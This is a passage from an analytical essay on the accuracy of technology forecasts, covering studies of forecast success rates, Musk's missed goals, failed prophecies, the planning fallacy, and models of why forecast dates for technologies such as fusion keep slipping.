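Uber's 2017 forecast of paid air taxi flights in 2023 would probably count as true by Kott and Perconti's test, but it fails Fye and colleagues'. Kott and Perconti would probably have reworded it as "an electric aircraft will carry passengers as an air taxi". China certified the design of EHang's pilotless EH216-S in October 2023, when EHang was already selling it. Fye and colleagues allow an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon, which is 1.8 years for a horizon of about six years, so paid flights had to begin by late 2024. They still hadn't begun two years later.

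The rule about dates is sometimes the more lenient one. A 1990 forecast for 2020 that came true in 2028 would satisfy it, because the eight-year delay is less than 30% of thirty years, but would fail Kott and Perconti's test. The rule about dates is stricter when a technology arrives early. One of the 81 forecasts, from a 1991 novel, is that drones would serve as scouts, but Israel had already used them that way over Lebanon in 1982. This forecast can get full credit under Kott and Perconti's rule, but would be wrong by decades under the rule about dates.

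That example suggests the 76% is partly due to forecasts of things that already existed or were well under way. The same list includes a 1996 forecast of stealthy cruise missiles, which the US Air Force already had. Kott and Perconti were also managers at the Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful. They found a higher figure, 89%, by counting forecasts that pointed to an active and advancing area of research, a test that a forecast of flying cars would pass today.

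Fye and colleagues' 14% is also less general than it looks, because they excluded forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers. Their study and Kott and Perconti's therefore cover mostly different horizons. The drop after ten years is still evidence that forecasts of more distant dates are less accurate, because forecasts with longer horizons already had a wider window in which to count as correct.

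Kott and Perconti mention two other long-range results. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, but the sample is small. The TechCast project, which forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries, reports that its ten-year forecasts are typically off by about three years in one direction and one in the other. These errors are much smaller than those Fye and colleagues found, but they appear to be based on experts' opinions about whether adoption had reached 30%.

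In 2001, a group of experts judged the chances of breakthroughs in Alzheimer's and heart disease over the next twenty years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, had a second group check the forecasts in 2017. The second group rated 15 of 17 predictions either close to correct or "directionally correct". "Directionally correct" is a generous standard, and James Watson's forecast of a cure for cancer might meet it because treatments did improve.

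| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Made by Americans, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled by 1976 | Under half |
| Albright | 100 made in 1967 for 2000 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight reviewers | About 45% |
| Mental health study | 18 made in 1981 for 2011 | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
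| Kott and Perconti | 81 made in the 1990s for about 2020 | Tested system, sale or experimental use by 2020 | 76% |
| Shekelle and Goldman | 17 made in 2001 for the next twenty years | Close, or right in direction | 15 of 17 |

The higher scores mostly come from judges who asked whether a technology existed or was developing in the predicted direction, while the low scores come from judges who also asked whether the forecast got the date right. To interpret a claim that a third, or three-quarters, of technology forecasts come true, a reader needs to know which test was used.

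### Why forecasts about information did better

In both kinds of study, forecasts about computing and information did better than those in other fields. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication came true, compared with about half at most in any other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 87% for forecasts of technologies that gather or process information, such as sensors and networks, and 65% for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Forecasts of weapons that strike a target in direct view scored 50%.

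Albright's explanation is that computing already had steady trends in 1967. Each year chips did more for less money, cheaper chips let more people experiment, and their inventions paid for the next improvement. A simple model shows why this helps a forecaster. Suppose a product becomes practical once its key component is *F* times cheaper, and the cost halves every *h* years. The wait is then

*t* = *h* × log₂ *F*.

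If the forecaster underestimates *F* by a factor of four, the product arrives 2*h* years late. In computing, where costs have halved roughly every two years, that is only four years. If costs fall by 3% a year, they halve about every 23 years, and the same mistake makes the product 46 years late. So forecasters of computing could badly misjudge what a product needed and still be nearly right about when it would arrive.

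Aircraft speed is a problem for this explanation, because it also had a steady trend in 1967. The speed record had risen steeply for six decades when a pilot flew the X-15 rocket plane at 4,520 miles an hour that October. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected much faster aircraft by 2000, but no piloted aeroplane has flown faster under its own power since. Albright could fairly answer that speed lacked the falling costs that let more people join in, and a forecaster could have noticed this at the time. But that would mean a steady trend supports a forecast only when there are also reasons to expect the trend to continue.

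Kurzweil neglected those reasons in his forecasts. According to Luu, he wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would grow by more than a year every year. American life expectancy was actually growing by about 0.2 years a year, and the growth was slowing. Kurzweil also expected computing to improve at an accelerating exponential rate, although chip engineers already expected some of its main gains to end soon.

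The economist John Kay, writing about the 1967 forecasts, points out that someone who had projected the past pace of progress would have expected too much in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life, and too little only in electronics. Falling costs also aren't enough to predict what buyers will choose. Kay notes that automated grocery stores became feasible but people didn't want them.

Kott and Perconti think the gap may reflect how mature the technologies were. Another possibility is that their test favours electronics, because a sensor is cheaper to build and try out than a new kind of tank.

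### Technologies that forecasters missed

Each of these accuracy rates is the share of forecasts on a list that came true, so it leaves out technologies that arrived but were not on the list. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it never expected.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, the review of MIT Technology Review's "breakthroughs", did count the successes that the magazine missed. Of the twelve technologies that had reached $10 billion in sales, the magazine had chosen only four. Three of the other eight had sales of more than $100 billion. The review partly attributes these omissions to the magazine's tendency to assume that important products start with scientific discoveries. Shekelle and Goldman's checkers likewise found three medical breakthroughs that the experts of 2001 had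 not predicted.

Forecasters sometimes foresee a technology but underestimate its use. In a much-repeated account, the consultancy McKinsey told the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s that about 900,000 Americans would have mobile phones by 2000. More than 100 million did. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* lists railways, cars and home computers as other technologies whose spread surprised people, sometimes including their inventors. Forecasts of flying cars, by contrast, overestimated adoption. A count of only promised products will include many overestimates and few underestimates, so it will make technology forecasts look more optimistic than they are.

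### Elon Musk's 602 goals

In June 2026 the New York Times published the largest count of one person's technology forecasts. *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一* (陈, 2026) describes how reporters went through more than 69,000 of Elon Musk's social media posts from 2011 to January 2026 and 19 Tesla investor calls since 2021. They kept 602 goals with future deadlines. They left out interviews and podcasts, so the count presumably misses some of his best-known forecasts.

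According to NDTV's *Elon Musk set 602 business goals in 15 years*, Musk met about 19% of the goals on time. Another 35% came late or never, 33% were impossible to verify, and about 13% weren't due yet. The often-repeated "fewer than one in five" is therefore a share of all 602 goals, including many that can't yet be called failures. Of the roughly 325 goals that were due and could be checked, Musk met about 114, or 35%, on time.

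The Daily Beast reports that Musk met nearly three-quarters of his goals for 2015 and fewer than half for 2020. Those rates are consistent with 19% overall because he set only 13 goals in 2015 and 27 in 2020, according to *Elon Musk* in the Croatian magazine Bug. He therefore met at most about 23 of those 40 goals and about 90 of the other 562, or 16%. 陈 gives a higher overall figure of three in ten, perhaps because it includes goals met slightly late.

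Musk's success rate has fallen even though the number of goals his companies achieve each year has changed little in the past five years. The number of promises has grown over that time, according to FlowingData's *Elon Musk's promise achievement rate over the years* (2026), and recent goals have had less time to come true.

SpaceX has a better record than the total suggests. About 150 of the goals concerned the company. It met 32% of them within a year of the target date, and 19% came later than that or never. The rest were too vague or too far in the future to check. SpaceX therefore met about 63% of the goals that could be checked within a year of the deadline, which supports the claim that it usually delivers, but late.

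The Times counted each statement separately, so each time Musk moved the date for a technology, he added another goal that could fail. More than 60 of the 602 goals were about self-driving, and 19 were about Mars. Musk has also moved his date for superhuman AI systems from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, as Marcus (2026) notes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. The 35% is therefore a good guide to whether his next date will hold, but not to whether the technology will ever arrive.

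## What do people do when their forecast fails?

Musk and most of the other forecasters described so far moved their dates at least once. Researchers have suggested that forecasters who do this may be protecting a belief, may keep underestimating the work, or may gain something by naming an early date. People also move their dates when they learn something new, so a changed date alone doesn't show the reason.

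### When the saucers did not come

The best-known account of a failed forecast is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. One message forecast a great flood on 21 December 1954, and her followers expected flying saucers to rescue them the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers and waited with the group. No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin reported a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. Her followers, who had been refusing most interviews, now called the newspapers themselves.

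Festinger and his colleagues concluded that failure had made the believers more eager to win converts. Their explanation became the theory of cognitive dissonance. People find it uncomfortable to hold two conflicting thoughts, so they change one or find a third that reconciles them, and a belief is easier to keep when more people share it. The psychologists expected this eagerness only if the belief was strong, the believer had made sacrifices for it, events could refute it, the believer recognised that they had done so, and other believers gave support. A technology promoter can meet all five conditions. Paul Moller, for example, had given decades to the Skycar and had engineers who agreed with him.

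*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly 2025) argues that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, read the researchers' notes in Festinger's papers, some of which the archive had only recently unsealed. He found that the group was recruiting months before the flood failed to come. In August 1954 Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, nobody printed the letter, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a UFO magazine. The psychologists also interpreted similar visits to Martin differently. They counted a visit in early December, when a man selling cemetery plots got over an hour of instruction, as part of a period of little recruiting, but presented one on 18 December, when an Air Force sergeant got an hour and a half,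 as a sign that the group was now recruiting hard.

Riecken also helped cause the reaction he had come to observe. The group took him for a spiritually important figure and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers didn't arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and declared that his doubts had gone. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Martin doesn't defend the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

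Kelly calls this recanting. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly pays too little attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. He and Kelly disagree about which belief to test. Kelly counts only belief in the dated prophecy, which ended within months. But Martin and the Laugheads gave up the date and kept the wider belief, as most technology forecasters do. Martin's remark about not being picked up physically redefined the prophecy, much as calling an air taxi a flying car redefines "flying car". Within two years she was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, so her forecast no longer had a date.

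Kelly's criticism also applies to the claim that believers usually persist. The sociologist Dawson (1999) concluded from a review of studies of failed prophecies that many groups survive. Kelly replies that researchers find surviving groups more easily than dead ones. Of five supposed survivors in J. Gordon Melton's well-known review, two had broken up at once, one had lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Similarly, Moller and Musk are famous for resetting their dates because they stayed in public view, while people who gave up on family aircraft after 1948 had no reason to announce it. Nobody knows what share of believers keep the goal after a failed forecast, and it may be smaller than the famous cases suggest.

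Dissonance theory doesn't depend on Martin's group alone. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to critics reposted from Psychology Today, points out that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow after a failure, or grow for ever. It cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then believed more strongly in his divinity. A 2024 replication of a different dissonance experiment, in which 39 laboratories had students write essays in favour of something they opposed, gave a mixed result. The students' attitudes moved towards their essays, as predicted, but those given more choice about writing moved no more than the others, which contradicts the theory. Defenders answer that even the students with less choice felt fairly free. *When Replication Fails* (2024), by Sleegers and colleagues, who took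 part in the project, calls it a "(mostly) failed" replication.

People seem to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done, but the evidence that a failed forecast strengthens belief is much weaker. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* says that if Kelly is right, the best example of the effect is Festinger's own team, who saw their prediction fail and campaigned for the theory anyway.

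### "Almost right"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has better evidence on how forecasters respond to failure, because he recorded their forecasts before the outcomes were known. Over almost twenty years he collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Collins writes in *Expert Political Judgment* that each expert rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

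For some forecasts Tetlock also asked how likely the outcome would be if the expert's own view of the situation were right, and how likely if the main rival view were right. These answers determine how far the expert should change their mind afterwards. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her view. She thinks a government has an 80% chance of falling if she is right and a 30% chance if her rivals are. If the government survives, Bayes' rule gives her new confidence as

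(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 40%.

She should therefore lower her estimate by 30 points. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that experts changed their estimates much less than this after a failure. The "foxes", who drew on many small ideas, made 59% of the required change, and the "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, made 19%. In this example, a fox would end up at about 52% and a hedgehog at about 64%.

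Tetlock catalogued seven arguments that experts used to avoid changing their minds. Five of them have close parallels in technology.

| Defence | The argument | A parallel in technology |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | I said what would happen if others did their part | Hall: engineers could have built a practical flying car if politics had allowed it |
| An outside shock | Something nobody could foresee got in the way | EHang: an accident to another kind of aircraft held up its approval |
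| Almost right | It nearly happened | Terrafugia had its US airworthiness certificate when it laid off its staff |
| Only the timing was off | It will still happen | Musk's defenders: SpaceX delivers, only late |
| The right mistake | It was better to err in this direction | An early date at least gets people working |

Any of these defences can be true. Some of Tetlock's experts expected Quebec to leave Canada, and they were nearly right, since it stayed by only about one percentage point in the 1995 referendum. But experts whose forecasts had failed rated the defences more highly than experts whose forecasts had come true did. This counts against the defences, because a forecaster who was right could just as easily have been lucky. Tetlock also tried giving partial credit for near misses and for events that might still happen, which narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not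 close it.

His experts mostly forecast events they couldn't control, such as elections and wars. People make a different mistake when they forecast their own work, as company founders do.

### Misjudging one's own work

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979, the tendency to expect one's own project to go smoothly while knowing that similar projects have usually run late. Kahneman's favourite example was a team he had joined to write a school textbook in Israel. The members, including a curriculum expert, guessed that it would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert answered that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

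In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students who were finishing an undergraduate thesis to predict when they would hand it in.

| | Days from the prediction |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| If everything went as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 |
| Actual | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the 37 students finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Projects do overrun by more than they underrun, so the average completion time can exceed an honest guess. But if the guesses had been true medians, about half the students would have met them, and the chance of 11 or fewer doing so would have been around 1%.

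The students had often finished work late, and further experiments looked at why they didn't use that experience. When students thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described their plans and rarely mentioned earlier projects. They blamed their past delays on unusual events, such as a broken computer, that they didn't expect to happen again, but they were less likely to excuse other people's delays this way. Reminding them of past assignments barely helped. Their predictions became realistic only when they also had to describe how they might finish the current assignment at their usual time.

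Companies explain delays by pointing to specific causes, and each explanation can be true. For example, a New Glenn rocket exploded, and Volocopter didn't get its certificate before the Olympics. These causes won't recur, but others usually arise, so a schedule that allows only for known causes will usually be too short.

But the planning fallacy alone can't explain the longest records of failure. Buehler's students took 1.64 times as long as they expected. Suppose a company makes the same error on a project that really needs ten years, and repeats it for the remaining work each time a date passes. It will forecast completion 6.1 years from the start, then 8.5, 9.4 and 9.8. Each delay is much shorter than the one before, because less work remains. Moller's Skycar and Musk's self-driving car, by contrast, stayed about a year away each time the date moved. A forecaster with a record like that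 has to be misjudging what the remaining work is, not just how fast it will go, which is closer to horizon bias. The students also knew what a finished thesis looked like, whereas people forecasting a city on Mars have no finished example to go by.

### What a promise earns

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of promises, whether or not they come true. In *Promising Technology* (1993), the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise becomes an obligation. Engineers claim that something is possible, funders and rivals take notice, and soon the engineers have to deliver it. In a 2006 review of this research, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente argued that expectations attract money and give partners a common plan, partly because each partner can see what the others are likely to do. A date helps with all of this because people can plan around it.

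Sometimes people make a forecast come true by acting on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s chip makers published joint roadmaps with dates for each improvement. Suppliers built machines to meet the dates because they expected everyone else to be ready by then. Promoters therefore have a defensible reason to name an ambitious date, since a cautious one might delay the technology. Forecasts are most likely to come true this way when many companies can each do part of the work and customers are already paying, as they were for chips.

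Forecasting an early date can also bring in money directly. In October 2016 Tesla began charging customers for a "Full Self-Driving Capability" package that it would deliver once the software was ready. Buyers can also push sellers to promise early dates. NASA wanted its Moon lander for 2024, and a bidder who said it needed until 2028 would have had little chance. Missing the date then harms a company less than one might expect, because since 1995 American law has protected companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts that carry meaningful warnings.

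Managers also use dates to push a team to work faster. In Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, Musk denies setting impossible goals, which he says demotivate people, but admits that he has always been optimistic about time. Whether early dates speed up work depends on the task. In experiments published in 2010, Buehler, Johanna Peetz and Griffin led some people to predict earlier finishing times than others. These people finished sooner if the task took a single sitting. If it had several stages, as building a rocket does, they started sooner but finished no earlier.

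Press coverage further reduces the consequences of missing a date. A company announces a new date with an event or a press release, but usually nobody announces that the old one has passed. Ford announced its driverless car in a press release, but the press reported the project's end as business news about its partner. The New York Times reporters who checked Musk's goals had to go through years of his posts, which is too much work for a short article about his latest date. Nobody seems to have counted how often such articles mention the earlier dates, so this part of the explanation is plausible but untested.

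People who hear a promise about a technology may believe it more firmly than the people who have to keep it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers closest to the work were less certain than the managers and officials who relied on it. General hopes for a technology can also survive after specific promises fail. Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard (2010) studied fuel cells for heating and powering buildings. Newspapers praised these fuel cells around 2001 and then largely stopped covering them. Companies withdrew their near-term promises, but people still expected fuel cells to matter one day, and much of the development work continued.

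### A public that keeps changing

Polls show how the public has responded to the same record. For fifty years, Gallup has asked Americans whether they favour trying to land people on Mars, and the Pew Research Center has repeated questions about the next fifty years in space.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | People will reach the Moon | 15% within 50 years (1949); 41% within 25 years (1957) |
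| Gallup | Favour an attempt to land people on Mars | 39% (1969), 43% (1999), 40% (2005), 53% (2019) |
| Pew | People will have colonies on other planets within 50 years | 33% (2014), 32% (2018) |
| Pew | People will routinely travel in space as tourists within 50 years | 50% (2018), 55% (2023) |

Gallup changed its question about the Moon between 1949 and 1957, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The difference is still large, and the second poll came just as the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Unlike most forecasters in this history, the public of 1949 was too pessimistic, since people reached the Moon within twenty years.

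The Mars question measures what people want, which differs from what they expect. Still, every official date for Mars between 1969 and 2019 was missed, and support was higher in 2019 than in 1969. About half of American adults in 2019 were born after the first Moon landing. Many of them never heard the promises of 1969, so we don't need a theory about how people defend their beliefs to explain why they weren't disappointed.

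Pew asked what people expected within fifty years, so the same answer refers to a later date in each poll. Someone who expected colonies in that time meant by 2064 in the 2014 poll and by 2068 in the 2018 poll. If a third of the public gives this answer in every poll, the expected date moves a year later every year, even if no one decides to change it. The two polls are too close together to show whether this will happen, and they are harder to compare because Pew asked by telephone in 2014 and online in 2018. No pollster seems to have repeated the same question about flying cars years apart.

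### Telling the explanations apart

Tetlock's experts defended their beliefs even though they answered confidentially, and Buehler's students underestimated their work even though they had no investors to please. This shows that people make these errors even when they have nothing to gain from a promise, but it doesn't show why any particular company missed its deadline.

The clearest sign that a forecast is strategic is a gap between the public date and the private one, because someone who is merely too optimistic should believe their own date. In late 2025, for example, SpaceX's internal schedule put the crewed Moon landing later than NASA's official date. In early 2021 Musk said he was highly confident that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. That March, according to a memo by California's vehicle regulator, Tesla's director of Autopilot software told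 officials that one of Musk's tweets on the subject didn't match "engineering reality". These cases show that some people inside each company expected less than the public heard, but not what Musk himself believed. He may have been optimistic about what his engineers told him.

Some researchers have treated failure to learn from past mistakes as evidence that forecasters mislead on purpose, but it is weaker evidence than interviews. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects, such as railways and bridges. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten, and the estimates had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg argued that honest planners would have learned, so the planners must have been misleading people to get projects approved. But Buehler's students hadn't learned from years of late homework either, and they had no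 financial reason to get their forecasts wrong. In interviews, some British planners did tell Flyvbjerg that they felt pressure to make their projects look good.

Outsiders' forecasts can also help show why a forecast was too early. When Buehler and his colleagues gave observers the same information as the person doing a task, the observers expected it to take longer than that person did. If informed outsiders with no stake in a project expect it to finish much later than its managers do, the managers' plans or incentives are probably at fault. If the outsiders expect it to finish just as early, an attractive picture of the goal may be misleading everyone.

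Dates can be too early even when nobody is biased or dishonest. Suppose ten founders each make an honest estimate of when a technology will be ready, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of three years. An investor backs the founder who names the earliest date. On average, the earliest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard deviations too early, so the funded company will miss its date by about 4.6 years. This happens because the investor chose the estimate that was too early by the most. A journalist who interviews the founder with the most exciting date makes the same choice.

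## When is it reasonable to move the date?

A forecaster's date can move later even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose someone thinks a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2050, so their median date is 2040. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, only the last ten years remain, and the median becomes 2045. If it hasn't arrived by 2045, the median becomes the middle of 2047. The forecaster has learned only that the technology hasn't arrived yet, which rules out the years that have passed.

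The expected wait still shrinks in this example, from ten years to five to two and a half, because the forecaster was certain from the start that the technology would come by 2050. Few people have grounds for such certainty. Without it, each missed date should also lower the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the technology will come at all.

### The letter in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, separated these two effects with a puzzle about a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The owner opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing.

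Let *p* be the starting chance that the letter is in the desk, *n* the number of drawers and *k* the number found empty. If the letter is in the desk, the chance that the first *k* drawers are empty is (*n* − *k*)/*n*. If it is somewhere else, they are certain to be empty. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the letter is in the desk after all:

[*p*(*n* − *k*)/*n*] / [*p*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)] = *p*(*n* − *k*) / (*n* − *pk*).

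The remaining *n* − *k* drawers share this chance equally, so the chance that the letter is in the next drawer is

*p* / (*n* − *pk*).

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

One student found a way to see this without algebra. A 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere is equivalent to two extra drawers that the owner can't open. At the start the letter could be in any of ten equally likely places, eight of them in the desk. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places are left, four of them in the desk.

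As the wait for a technology goes on, the chance that it will arrive in the next year can therefore rise while the chance that it will ever arrive falls. People find this hard to accept. Of the 61 students who tried the desk problem and a similar one about a late bus, only 12 saw that one chance rises while the other falls, and none got all the numbers right for either problem. Many kept one of the chances fixed. Some insisted that the letter was 80% likely to be in the desk however many drawers were empty, while others took off 10 percentage points for each empty drawer.

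Falk and colleagues then drew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of the answers were right in one group and more than half in another. But nobody in either group then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. So it would be surprising if many people made this calculation correctly for a technology, where nobody gives them the starting numbers.

Setting *p* = 1 means believing that the technology is inevitable. Falk and colleagues take their example from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. As the busts break and turn out to be empty, his confidence that the pearl exists stays at 100%, and his hope for the next bust rises until he is certain that the last one contains the pearl, which it does. Had he started at 50%, he should have given the last bust only a one in seven chance. A person who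 starts at 100% can treat every failure as a step towards success, and no number of failures will change their mind.

Technology differs from the desk in ways that mostly weaken the case for rising hope. The desk's owner can count the drawers, but nobody knows how many approaches to a flying car remain. Engineers also tend to try the most promising approach first, so the next one may be less likely to work than the last.

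### Three models of waiting

We can compare how forecasts move by their *slippage rate*, the number of years a forecast date moves later for each year that passes. In the opening example the date moves five years in ten, so the rate is a half. The best test case is fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atoms, as the Sun does. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and it has the most famous slipping date in technology. Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* traces the printed history of the joke in its title to a remark by the physicist Robert Park in BusinessWeek in 1990.

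The forecasts behind the joke were serious. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reports that in February 1968 the physicist David Rose expected full-scale development to begin within five years and fusion to reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that. That meant 2003 at the latest. A 1971 chart by another physicist, Richard Post, showed commercial fusion by 1990, according to OODA Loop's *Fusion forever the energy of tomorrow*. No fusion plant supplies a grid today. Three simple models describe how the wait for such a technology could change.

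If a technology needs a known amount of work and people do it at a steady pace, its expected date doesn't move. If the pace depends on money, the date slips when funding falls short. Several fusion researchers explain the delay this way. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expects progress "in proportion to resources and funding", and Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, blames the delay on decades of inadequate budgets. The funding history gives them some support. In 1976 American planners drew up five budgets for fusion and thought that the lowest might never lead to a working power plant. For most of the time since, the United States has spent less than that after inflation.

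But Ma and Romero Talamás would both benefit from more funding, and nobody knows how much work is left. A laser facility at Ma's laboratory has produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers fire one to three times a day, and a power plant would need about ten shots a second.

**A constant hazard rate.** Suppose instead that a technology has the same chance of arriving every year, say 2.3%. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *m* years is 0.977^*m*, which falls to a half after about 30 years. The same calculation applies however long people have already waited, so a sound forecaster would say "30 years" in 1960, 1990 and 2020, and the slippage rate is exactly one. Seventy years without success would not be very surprising, since the chance is 0.977^70, or about 20%.

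So fusion could always be 30 years away without anyone having made a mistake. But the model fits best when success depends on a lucky discovery and failed attempts teach little. That describes fusion poorly, because researchers have built better machines and learned from the old ones.

**A power law.** After 60 years in the field, Turchi (2022) remembers the promises differently in *Fusion power's future*. A decade into the research, people promised a reactor in another decade, after two decades they promised it in two more, and after three decades in three. Each promised wait was as long as the time already spent. This pattern would follow if the chance of still waiting after *t* years fell in proportion to 1/*t*. That chance halves whenever *t* doubles, so after *t* years there is an even chance of waiting at least another *t*. The slippage rate is then two, meaning that the forecast date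 moves back two years for every year that passes.

Moving the date can also be sound reasoning, because someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is learns from each failed decade that it is probably harder than they thought. But the date doesn't have to keep moving forever. Turchi notes that people told the same joke about electric rocket engines as about fusion, and those engines now fly on hundreds of spacecraft. He thinks quick, cheap tests ended the pattern for electric engines, and that the size and cost of fusion experiments may prevent the same thing from happening with fusion.

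| Model | The wait | Slippage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known amount of work, steady pace | Shrinks by a year each year | 0 |
| Equally likely at any time in a fixed period | Shrinks by half a year each year | ½ |
| Constant hazard rate | Stays the same | 1 |
| Power law, as Turchi remembers it | Grows by a year each year | 2 |

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to measure what scientists had expected. They fitted curves to 45 statements published between 1986 and 2022. The implied dates below are calculated from their results by simple addition.

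| Around | Expected wait | Implied date | Slippage rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 0 |

On these figures, fusion forecasts first followed Turchi's pattern, then the joke, and then settled on a date that stopped moving. But the data are weak evidence. Takeda and his colleagues counted around a dozen versions of the joke among their 45 forecasts. They also recorded a forecast of 50 years from a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Straight lines fitted to the data show the wait getting shorter, but the trend is too weak to distinguish from chance. Only the curves, which rise and then fall, fit significantly better than chance.

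Takeda also co-founded a fusion company, and part of the recent optimism comes from companies like it. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes that commercial fusion could come within 10 to 20 years. It is encouraging that the forecast date has not slipped for a decade, but 2040 is still too far away to know whether the forecast will hold.

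### A test for bias

If sound forecasters can have slippage rates of a half, one or two, a slipping date doesn't prove bias. The better test is whether the revisions were predictable, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year already has a reason to raise it now.

The forecaster in the opening example passes this test, even though it was clear in 2030 that the date would move to 2045 if nothing happened by 2040. The test applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, which should not be expected to rise or fall when averaged over everything that might happen. In 2030 the technology had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance of arriving by 2045. By 2040 the chance for 2045 would be either 100%, if the technology had arrived, or 50%, if it hadn't, and these two equally likely outcomes average to 75%. Someone who looks only at technologies that never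 arrived will always see dates move later.

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. If the forecasters had used all their information, their revisions would have been uncorrelated with their earlier ones. In 50 of 51 tests the correlation was positive, so a forecaster who had just raised a number was likely to raise it again. The tests were probably not independent, since many forecasters follow the same economy, but chance alone would have made only about half of the correlations positive. Nordhaus's forecasters had little in common with rocket companies, and it seems people often absorb news too slowly even when they forecast for a living.

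As a rough test, a sound forecaster should move a technology date earlier about as often as later while the date is still far off. NASA has moved its Artemis Moon landing later four times in a row, which would happen one time in sixteen if each move were equally likely to go either way. NASA had to delay the landing because Vice President Pence had set the 2024 date for political reasons.

The other version counts the median dates that pass without the technology arriving. If a forecaster's median date is sound, the technology has an even chance of arriving by then. If it doesn't arrive, the forecaster names a new median date, which, if sound, again has an even chance of being met. A forecaster whose medians are sound should miss five in a row only one time in 32. This calculation requires each forecast to be made after the previous date has passed, because ten forecasts that all name 2025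 can fail for the same reason.

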